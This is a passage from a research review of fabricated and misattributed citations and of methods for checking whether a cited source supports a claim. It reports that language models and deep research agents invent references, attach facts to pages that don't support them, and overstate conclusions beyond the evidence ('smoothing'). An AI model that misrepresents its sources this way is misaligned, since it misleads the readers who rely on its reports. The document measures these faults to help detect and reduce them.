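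Neither audit shows who or what produced a given reference. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible cause besides language models.

### Machine-learning conferences

Much alignment research appears at machine-learning conferences, and audits of conference papers also disagree about how common fabricated citations are. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company's staff confirmed 100 probable fabricated citations in 53 of them, about 1%. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem found at least two likely fabricated citations in about 5% of papers from the same conference.

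Differences in definition may explain part of the gap, since Russinovich and colleagues also count real works cited with substantially wrong authors. Errors by RefChecker, the program they built for the audit, may explain more of it. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker on 104 references they had checked by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine ones. Russinovich and colleagues ignored small discrepancies and searched the web again for doubtful cases, so their error rate was presumably much lower. Still, "one in twenty" refers to likely cases, so the 1% is safer to quote as a minimum.

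In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined papers from eight AI and security conferences. They found at least one invalid citation in 1.61% of papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, and confirmed every case by hand. The earlier figure is a reminder that people made such errors without AI. Sixteen papers cite a paper on AugMix, a real method, under the same wrong title, presumably because researchers copied it from one another.

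A higher share of submissions than of accepted papers had fabricated references. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports that the ICLR 2026 chairs rejected 647 of 19,525 submissions (3.3%) for fabricated references.

### The false-alarm problem

Fabricated citations are rare enough in published work that even an accurate checker's flags can be mostly wrong. A checker that wrongly flags one genuine reference in a thousand would produce about 97,000 false alarms over the 97 million references in the *Lancet* audit. Even if it caught all 4,046 fabrications that Topaz and colleagues reported, only 4% of its flags would be right. But 91% of the flags from their own system were right, so about 360 of the 4,046 were mistakes, or one false alarm for every 270,000 references.

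General-purpose models have done much worse than one in a thousand. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts. The faulty ones included fabrications and real papers cited with a wrong author or venue. The researchers also used an artificial set, made by altering real references.

| System | Faulty references caught, real manuscripts | Genuine references flagged, real manuscripts | Genuine references flagged, artificial set |
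|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 17% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 95% | 5% | 4% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set represents real manuscripts well, and GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in both. But GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references in one set and nearly half in the other, so a low false-alarm rate on artificial data is weak evidence of how a checker will perform on real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues also noticed that commercial models did not reliably search when told to, which may explain some of the variation. These models are now several releases old, so the table is better evidence of how to test a checker than of what current models can do.

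The reliability of a flag also depends on where the reference came from. When CiteAudit's checker was tested on real manuscripts, 75% of its flags were correct, but 14% of the references in that test were faulty. With the same error rates, only about 7% of its flags would be correct on arXiv papers, where Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references are fabricated. About 82% would be correct on a list that a model had written from memory, if 20% of the references were fabricated. An assistant should therefore take a flag on its own draft seriously and be slower to conclude that a published paper contains a fabricated reference.

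Sorting correctly flagged citations from false alarms takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues started with 2,530 flagged citations and confirmed 739 as invalid, which took 16 people about a month. In computing education, the audit in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references, and the researchers could confirm 30 as fabricated.

### Unverified before fabricated

Most references that a search fails to find are real. İlter ran a second search on the doubtful references and then judged each one. Of the 138 that the second search did not find, seven were fabricated. Another 57 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar works, 43 were ordinary publications that were later found, and 13 were real works missing from the databases. Most of the rest were real works whose entries had been damaged in extraction. İlter had help from an AI model but no second human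 judge, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

The mistaken 17% in İlter's first version came largely from errors in extracting references from PDFs. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program treated the next words as part of the DOI, failed to resolve it and recorded it as invented. None of the 939 citations that the first version labelled as phantoms matched a reference İlter later judged fabricated. Translated titles can also cause false positives. ICLR (2026) says its checking system had a "significant false positive rate" and flagged references whose non-English titles the citing authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each paper with a flagged reference before the chairs rejected any.

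A false accusation can seriously harm a researcher. GPTZero says that a single unverifiable reference in a submission to EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, may lead to rejection and may bar every author from submitting that year and the next. Alignment researchers may face a higher risk of false accusations than most, because databases list much of their literature late or not at all.

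An assistant should mark a source it can't find as "unverified" and note where it searched and whether each search ran, because a database that timed out gives no evidence either way. Li and colleagues likewise add a "potential" class between real and hallucinated for unresolved cases, such as nicknames and non-academic sources. The assistant should call a citation fabricated only after searching by title, author and venue without success, and preferably after tracing parts of the reference to different real works. While the source remains unverified, the assistant can't use it to support the claim.

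### What retrieval prevents

A model that writes references from memory combines words that usually occur together, such as a well-known author, a suitable venue and a likely title. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% were fabricated, depending on the model. With retrieval, the assistant finds a real record first and can copy the details from it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that grounding citations in authoritative databases consistently reduces both fabrication and errors in individual fields. When models cite real papers from memory, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often, so ordinary code, not the model, should copy the DOI into the reference.

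Fabricated citations have persisted despite the spread of search tools. Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, and they suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may reflect assistants that generate citations from live web pages. Some authors presumably still use models without search, and a search can also return fabricated entries already in the databases.

Retrieval does even less to prevent misattributed citations, which refer to real works that don't say what the writer attributes to them. The database supplies the title, authors and DOI, but the model still writes the sentence that cites the work, perhaps after reading only a snippet. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than fabrication and harder to detect. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of the model Claude, reports a RefChecker screening of its first 26 references.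 All 19 warnings concerned preprints that had since been published or variant venue names, and the study notes that the screening doesn't establish that the sources support the claims near them. Porter and Jick's letter would also have passed every check in this section in each of the 439 articles that cited it as evidence that addiction is rare.

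## Checking whether the source supports the claim

A misattributed citation refers to a real work, so the assistant can find the error only by opening the source and comparing it with the claim. Medical researchers call these mistakes quotation errors, and their counts since the 1980s give some idea of how often human authors make them.

### How often human authors get it wrong

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies in which raters had compared citing sentences with their sources. It estimated that 25.4% of references had an error of content and that 11.9% had a major one, where the source does not support the claim at all. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated rates of 16.9% for all content errors and 8.0% for major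 ones.

Dividing quotation errors by the number of references gives a higher rate than dividing them by the number of quotations, because an article quotes each of its references about 1.6 times on average. Many of the older studies reported only the number of references. In 2025 Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of quotations, which lowered the error rate for their original 28 studies from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no trend in error rates over the whole period. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) had already used quotations as the denominator and reported a rate of 14.5%, after excluding cases where authors cited a review instead of the original study. Individual studies vary far more than these averages, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

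The errors are of several kinds. Mogull describes a paper that cited an article by Lowe to support the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, although Lowe wrote about treatment and never mentioned causes. Another paper reported that its patients had less lead in their blood than is usually associated with kidney failure, and cited a study of rats whose kidney failure persisted after their lead levels returned to normal. Raters count both as major errors, even though Lowe's article doesn't address the claim and the rat study, if anything, contradicts it.

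Minor errors include slips, such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. They also include overgeneralizations. One paper stated that vitamin A levels in the blood had no association with cancer, when the source covered only breast cancer. Authors made the same kind of mistake when they extended the finding in Porter and Jick's letter from hospital patients to everyone who takes opioids. An assistant should therefore not assume that partial support is a small problem just because medical raters class it as minor.

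Human raters do not always agree about these cases. Agreement averaged a kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that measured it, but Jergas and Baethge found only one study that reported it separately for minor errors, and there it was 0.26. They give an example from their earlier work, a sentence like "for a long time psychiatrists have debated" some question. They accepted it as correct if the references were examples of the debate, although a strict reader would want a source that says the debate is long-standing. Under the labels used here, such a reference gives partial support at most, because one contribution to a debate shows that people disagree but not for how long.

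### Checking one citation step by step

The finding about quotation errors has itself been slightly misquoted. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, quotes a speech in which Holden Thorp said that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent what the cited paper found. Schneider's post links to the 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas. An assistant that repeated Thorp's sentence and cited the meta-analysis for it would repeat the misquotation.

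The first step is to split the sentence into its separate assertions. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, includes a checking prompt that does this. In one of its examples, the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. A source that gives only the launch date covers half of the claim, while two sources that give one fact each cover all of it together. Thorp's sentence makes three assertions: the rate is 17%, it holds for the general literature, and the citations in question misrepresent findings. The checker must keep the qualifying words when it splits a sentence, because without "in the general literature", the rest would be much easier to support.

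The assistant then looks for the passages that bear on each part of the claim, in the whole document if it can get it. The meta-analysis's abstract gives the rate and the field, medicine. Only the body of the paper explains that the total includes "secondary quotations", which cite a review for a finding from an earlier study. An assistant that read only the abstract would not learn that some of the 17% may report the finding correctly but credit the wrong paper.

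The assistant should next compare the claim's scope and strength with the source's. Scope means who or what was studied, where, when and under what conditions, and strength means the reported size and certainty of the effect. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, requires the model to preserve "all conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications". Under the same prompt, different operating conditions do not establish a contradiction. In alignment research, an experiment in which one model deceived its users partly supports the claim that language models deceive people. That result isn't contradicted by a second experiment in which a different model, under different instructions, did not deceive its users.

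In the example, the number matches, but Baethge and Jergas studied only medicine and classed just 8.0% of quotations as major errors, so the right label is partial support. The source would fully support the claim if the assistant rewrote it to say that about 17% of quotations in medical articles contain some error and about 8% contain major errors.

Sometimes the assistant can't open the source, or gets only part of it. *CompareDR* has a separate label for this, "insufficient material", and specifies that a failed download is not a contradiction. The five evidence labels apply only when somebody has read the source, so an assistant also needs a way to record that it hasn't. It should not label a paper "silent" if it has seen only the abstract.

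A checking model may also start to judge whether a source is believable when its task is to report what the source contains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a Claude Sonnet model reported about 99% of documents as written when they confirmed a claim, but only 67% when they asserted a conflicting one. When the model reasoned step by step first, those shares fell to 42% and 10%, and its reasoning assessed the source's credibility. Such doubts can be valuable, but they belong in the field for the assistant's own judgement, because if they change the relation field, the user can no longer tell what the source says.

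The last step is to store the passage, word for word, with its location and the version of the document. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), an entry in a competition on checking scientific citations, describes the same requirement. Systems had to distinguish direct support from overstatement, a merely related topic and irrelevance, and name the paragraphs that justified each label. A stored passage lets a person check the label in seconds. It is also worth using ordinary code to confirm that the quoted words occur in the source. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a test of three AI tools on a set of 102 articles, every article that the tools named existed, but one tool, NotebookLM, altered seven quotations. The researchers also found a quotation that was attributed to an article but came from a referee's comment. A search for the exact words would catch the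 altered quotations, and the misattributed one too if the file holds the article without its reviews.

### Partial support in SemanticCite

*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) presents a program that carries out most of these steps. Haan was motivated by an earlier study that put the citation error rate in prestigious science journals at 25%. The program cuts a source into overlapping pieces of 512 characters and selects 15 that are close to the claim in meaning and 15 that share its words. It then ranks these and passes the best three to a language model. The model labels the citation as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, and returns its reasons and the pieces of text. The three pieces total about 1,500 characters, so they may leave out a limitation stated elsewhere in the paper.

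Haan calls a citation partially supported when the source contains the core of the claim but the citing text omits a qualification or overstates the result. For example, a writer might claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in the risk of cardiovascular disease when the source says that the reduction was up to 50% in some studies and that results vary. This label is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it shows which correction is needed. The writer should restore the missing qualification if the claim is partially supported, but remove the claim or find another source if it is unsupported.

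The boundaries between Haan's labels are less clear in the examples than in the definitions. Three of the examples turn a hedged finding into a certainty, but each has a different label.

| Claim | What the source says | Haan's label |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular risk | Up to 50% in some studies; results vary | Partially supported |
| Drinking coffee cures cancer | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers; not conclusive | Unsupported |
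| Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis | Effectiveness varies with age, dose and existing deficiency | Uncertain |

The vitamin D example would be better labeled "contradicts" than "uncertain", because a source reporting that a treatment works to varying degrees is evidence against the claim that the treatment prevents every case. SemanticCite has no "contradicts" label, because its "unsupported" label covers both claims that the source never addresses and claims that it contradicts.

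The program also rewrites each sentence before checking it and removes the researchers' names. For example, it turns a statement that Smith and colleagues found exercise reduced cardiovascular risk by 30% into "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". This makes the passage easier to find, but it erases the difference between reporting a finding and endorsing it. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in their patients, and an assistant can accurately report this while thinking they were wrong. Without their names, the sentence becomes a claim about addiction, for which the letter is poor evidence. A checker should keep the attribution and, if the assistant also endorses the finding, test the finding as a separate claim.

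Haan tested three versions of the program's model on 112 citations. The two larger ones matched the reference labels about 66% of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 0.50. The reference labels came from another language model, GPT-4.1, and no person checked them, so these figures measure agreement between models. Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of 84%, which gives partial credit for near misses. This measure is generous because a model that was wrong by one step on every citation would score 67%.

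Claims with several references are also harder to check, as Haan acknowledges. SemanticCite checks each source alone, so when two papers together prove a claim, it may rate each as partial support. The prompt in *Dr.Credit* deals with this by testing the sources one at a time and then all together. An assistant should store both results, since a reader who opens only one of the papers will not find the whole claim there.

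### How often deep research agents get it wrong

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied a simpler check to many more citations. They had 14 models write cited reports from web searches, used a program to extract each cited sentence, and fetched the cited pages. They asked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A judge model answered the second and third questions.

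For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 81% and 96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 77%, while the rate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 54%. So a link that opens a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence, though most readers will check no further.

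Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches and page visits) two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Opus 4.6's fell by 22. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models were overloaded with information and attached facts to the wrong pages once they had many to choose from.

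These results are hard to interpret because a citation scores 1 if the page supports the facts and 0 if the page contradicts them, doesn't contain them, or leaves the judge uncertain. The 23% to 61% of citations that failed therefore include errors, true statements with the wrong link, and pages that the judge couldn't make sense of. A failed citation doesn't show that the sentence is false. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how chatbots search the web in real use, some claims were supported only by pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 3.33 for factual accuracy, only slightly below the 3.47 for claims supported by the attached citation.

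The program that extracted the sentences also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, and the page supports the last sentence but the first three are the model's own commentary, the program records one pass and three failures. Models often cite a whole paragraph with a single link, so the rule isn't unreasonable, but it matches some sentences to sources that the model may never have meant for them. If the models wrote longer passages per link when they had more material, the pass rate would have fallen even with no change in accuracy. Baethge and Jergas advise human authors to put each reference directly after the claim it supports. When an assistant does this, its checker has to guess much less about which claims each source is meant to support.

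Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 questions, but the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, so they probably ran 30 per model. GPT-5.4 passed on 48% of citations in the main comparison, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but in the search-depth experiment it scored below 48% whenever it made more than 2 calls. The percentages for Opus 4.6 at 10, 50 and 70 calls are consistent with samples as small as 39 to 49 citations. The decline is fairly steady in both models and probably real, but the drop to 17% comes from one setting for one model, so I would not base a rule about the number of searches on it.

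### Tests of newer models

The models in that test are now several releases old. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer ones for a subtler fault they call smoothing. A smoothed claim has some supporting evidence but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. In one example, an agent concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, a rival kind of image generator. One paper it cited reports that human judges preferred Emu3, a token model, to a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower on an automatic test.

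To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report and ran two searches through all the documents the report cited, one for evidence supporting the conclusion and one for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then compared the conclusion with the results of both searches and scored it from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. Scores of 3 or more count as materially misleading, and scores of 4 or more as severe. The table gives the range over four sets of questions.

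| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

These rates cover only main conclusions, which are more prone to overstatement than ordinary factual sentences, so they are not comparable with Onweller and colleagues' pass rates. They do show that newer models still have the problem. The results also count against a simple version of the overload theory. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. Singha Roy and colleagues only observed this pattern, whereas Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches, so both results may be right.

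Singha Roy and colleagues think that agents smooth partly because they don't read their sources, and note that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so failing to open pages can't explain most of the differences in the table.

Checking a report against every document it cites still leaves out the documents the agent never read. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that what an agent finds early affects its later queries and when it decides to stop searching. A report can therefore cite every source correctly and still rest on an unrepresentative selection of evidence.

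Newer models do better when the sources are few and the task is narrow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models the relevant sections of four medical guidelines and asked them 222 clinical questions. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a judge model rated only 37.1% as fully supported by their quotations. Nearly all the rest had partial support, usually because the quotation covered only some of the details in the sentence.

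GPT-5.4 was evaluated in both this test and Onweller and colleagues'. Its quotations fully supported 76% of its claims about the guidelines, while its pass rate on the open web was 48%. The tests used different judges and questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that citation errors come largely from handling many web pages of uneven quality, and less from an inability to match a sentence to a passage.

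### Where the errors enter

A failed citation in a finished report doesn't show which part of the system went wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the open-source systems AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters, and AI-Q has a planner.

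Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence with the material the agent had in front of it, not with the original web pages. A judge model applies the following tests in order and stops at the first failure.

1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
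3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the agent carried over to the sentence. If these are not enough to support it, the sentence has insufficient citations.

In one example of an uncited output, a researcher's note correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings, but the orchestrator dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. In an example of insufficient citations, a researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from other documents, which the researcher did not cite.

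The distinction matters because a missing citation is easy to restore from the agent's input, whereas a hallucinated sentence has to be removed or changed. The hallucination category is broad, however, because it includes sentences with one unsupported detail as well as sentences the agent made up entirely.

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to 200 sentences or snippets from each kind of agent, across 20 questions. The table shows the share of them that contained an error.

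| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest errors. The exception among the searchers is AI-Q's, whose summaries combine all the pages a query returned. Model quality also matters. AI-Q and MS-Agent use a stronger model for the orchestrator than for the researchers. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attached invented statistics to real sources.

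To find the origin of an error in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues first ran the four tests on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had made an error, they attributed the error to it and stopped. Otherwise, they tested the agent that had written the supporting passage. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator and 14.8% from the researcher agents. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults.

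AI-Q's orchestrator caused 84.7% of the final errors, even though its researchers erred more than twice as often. This is partly because many faulty notes never reach the report, and partly because the tracing rule attributes each error to the last agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invented a number and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore a good guide to where a developer could intervene, but it doesn't mean that the researchers' notes were sound.

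Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q, each on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. Citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have one supporting them, rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and 69.6% with the instruction. Citation precision, which falls when a report includes citations that don't support their sentences, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and 91.0% with the instruction. The quality of the reports stayed the same.

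The gains in recall are not much larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so they could be partly luck. The rise in precision with the snippets is more convincing. Both repairs take almost no effort, so they are worth trying even on this evidence. The judge is also imperfect. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same category as human annotators 76% of the time (kappa 0.62), while the kappa between annotators was 0.71.

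### Showing the writer more of each source

If summaries of summaries cause errors, giving the writer more of the original text should help. Chaganti (2026) tested this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* with a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 topics in machine learning and language technology, a literature close to alignment research, and Chaganti varied how much of each source it was given. The cited sources supported 45% of the model's cited claims when it was given 400 characters per source, and 58% when it was given 1,500. Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters.

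In a second version, Chaganti gave the model the papers that human authors had cited on each topic, and the share rose from 0.37 to 0.58. Better sources thus did not affect whether the model represented them correctly, once it could see enough of them. They did improve coverage. When the model had to find its own sources, it cited only about 40% of the papers that the human authors had cited, however much of each it could read.

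These results come from one small model, and 1,500 characters is only about the length of an abstract. Chaganti always showed the beginning of each document, so the benefit may come from reaching the end of the abstract rather than from the amount of text. A program scored the claims, and a second program agreed with it only moderately (a kappa of 0.50) but found a similar rise. Chaganti also cites an earlier study, WebCiteS, in which replacing selected snippets with full pages made citations worse. A larger model can read whole papers, but its accuracy may not keep rising at the same rate.

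The experiment and Onweller and colleagues' results together suggest that an assistant with limited time should read more of each source before looking for more sources. Even at the higher setting, though, 42% of the small model's cited claims lacked support, so reading more doesn't remove the need to check claims against their sources.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

An assistant can cite sources as it writes, or write the text first and look for supporting sources afterward. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Saxena and others that found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness in the two methods. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why combining them may work better than using either alone. After their models had answered with quotations, the researchers searched the same guideline sections again for passages that would fully support the remaining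 claims. The share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. The guidelines supported most of the models' claims, but the models had quoted too little of the relevant text.

Chaganti had less success with repairs to a finished draft. A program either removed the weak claims, rewrote them or attached different citations. All three methods raised the share of supported claims from 0.44 to between 0.66 and 0.69, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from 0.39 to between 0.27 and 0.30. The repairs mostly worked by discarding weak citations. Zhang and colleagues probably had more success because their models had written from full sections of the guidelines, which contained better passages to cite. Chaganti's model had been given only the opening of each paper and had often made claims that went beyond it.

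Searching for a source after writing the sentence is also risky, because the assistant is then looking for agreement and may settle for a passage that merely resembles the claim. The second search that Singha Roy and colleagues use, for evidence that limits or contradicts a claim, is a sensible way to reduce this risk. A reasonable order is to collect passages first, write from them with the citations attached, and then check each finished sentence against the full source for anything that supports, limits or contradicts it.

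If that check turns up a better source, the assistant should replace the old citation or add the new source beside it, but should not upgrade the old source's label. *CompareDR* has an explicit rule that supplementary sources cannot "repair" the verdict on the original citation.

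## Classifying how later papers cite a source

A source can support a claim but no longer be credible, because later researchers failed to repeat the experiment or found a flaw in it. To find out, an assistant has to look at the papers that cite the source, and there may be hundreds. Leung and colleagues had two people classify all 608 articles that cited Porter and Jick's letter, but doing that for every footnote in a report is impractical.

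A citation-intent classifier is a program that takes a passage in which a later paper cites the source and assigns it a rough class, such as background, use of a method or comparison of results. The assistant can then open the papers that seem to have built on the finding or disputed it, and skip most of those that only list it. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) mentions earlier work by Bezerra in which filtering a citation network by intent changed which papers ranked as central.

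### How a classifier works

The program first extracts the sentence containing the citation from the later paper's full text. Since one sentence may cite several works, it tags the reference in question. It may then add context. For example, Liu and colleagues gave the language model they used as a classifier the citing paper's title, the section heading and the adjacent sentences, but no information about the cited paper. Finally, the program picks a class from a fixed list.

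In the sentence about SVM Light quoted earlier, the words "which confirms" would probably be enough to classify the citation. Many citing sentences contain no such phrase. Kunnath and colleagues also note that authors often mention a work later in the paper by naming its method or dataset, without citing it again. A program that searches for citation markers will miss those passages.

In the first automatic systems, researchers chose the clues, such as particular phrases or the section in which a citation appeared, and the program learned how much each one should count. Cohan and colleagues trained a neural network to classify citations and, as side tasks, to predict the title of the section a sentence came from and whether the sentence needed a citation. Since then, most researchers have started from SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific papers, and fine-tuned it by adjusting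 its internal weights on labelled citing sentences. The newest method is prompting, in which researchers give a general-purpose language model the sentence, the list of classes and perhaps a few labelled examples, without training it further.

The table shows F1 scores on the two most common test collections, SciCite with three classes and ACL-ARC with six.

| System | Method | SciCite | ACL-ARC |
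|---|---|---|---|
| Jurgens and colleagues' classifier, 2018 | Hand-built features | – | 0.53 |
| Structural scaffolds, 2019 | Neural network with side tasks | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| SciBERT, 2019 | Fine-tuning | 0.85 | – |
| VarMAE, 2022 | Fine-tuning, after extra training on text from the field | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 2025 | Prompting | 0.80 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 2025 | Fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.68 |
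| CiteFusion, 2025 | Several fine-tuned models combined | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Falcon 7B, 2026 | Fine-tuning | – | 0.73 |

Test conditions differed somewhat between these systems, so a gap of two or three points means little. Even so, scores on ACL-ARC have hardly changed since 2022.

### Prompting against fine-tuning in open models

The two Qwen rows come from *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 open models from five families. The models had 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each was tested with zero, one, five and ten examples per class. Qwen 2.5 14B scored highest on both collections. With no examples, it scored 0.75 on SciCite and 0.50 on ACL-ARC. Examples raised those scores to about 0.80 and 0.62, though another table in the paper lists a best ACL-ARC score of 0.65. Fine-tuning the same model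 added about seven points on each collection.

The form of the question mattered more than most other settings. Koloveas and colleagues tested prompts that ended with "Class:" and prompts that listed the classes as multiple-choice options. Of the best-scoring configurations on SciCite, 93% used multiple choice, a format that developers of research assistants can easily adopt.

In *Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification*, Vodička, Šmíd and colleagues (2026) compared four open language models and SciBERT on ACL-ARC. According to Bezerra and Amancio's summary, F1 scores without examples ranged from 0.014 to 0.476, depending on the model and how much surrounding text it received. Fine-tuning raised Falcon 7B's score to 0.733. Vodička and colleagues call this a new best result, but VarMAE's 2022 score was higher, unless the two teams calculated F1 differently.

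The new AC3 collection may be the more useful contribution for an assistant. Its seven classes separate neutral acknowledgements from criticism, compliments and contradiction. Neither SciCite nor ACL-ARC has a class for disagreement, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show that a classifier can find papers that dispute a source.

### When models disagree with each other

*LLMs in Citation Intent Classification* (Fogelson, Trišović and Thompson, 2025) uses text closer to alignment research because it classifies how scientists cite foundation models, the large AI models that others build on. It covers about 300 citations, each with a three-sentence window, and uses three classes: context, uses and extends. GPT-4.1-mini scored an F1 of 0.67 and LLaMA 3.1 scored 0.50. LLaMA's score rose only to 0.52 when a second OpenAI model reclassified its output.

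They also scored the models against one another, treating one model's labels as correct. The average F1 was about 0.49 to 0.50, so an assistant could describe a source's reception quite differently depending on which model its developer had chosen. The models were small or mid-sized even for 2025, and 300 citations is a small sample, but the sample doesn't explain a disagreement this large.

All the systems also erred toward interpreting sentences generously and choosing a positive class, a tendency Fogelson and colleagues call "classifier sycophancy". Smaller models often confused the citing authors with other people. For instance, if a paper mentioned that another team had used LLaMA, a model might record that the paper's own authors had used it. An assistant using such a classifier would exaggerate how much later work built on a source.

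### What happens without the citing sentence

Full text is often hard to get, but titles, abstracts and author lists are free in most databases, so Bezerra and Amancio tested whether a language model could classify a citation without the citing sentence. They gave eight open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters four versions of each citation: the citing sentence alone, the sentence with both papers' abstracts and authors, the abstracts alone, and the author lists alone. They kept only citations for which all this information was available, so that every version covered the same ones. This left 1,466 of the 1,861 test items in SciCite and 92 of the 139 in ACL-ARC.

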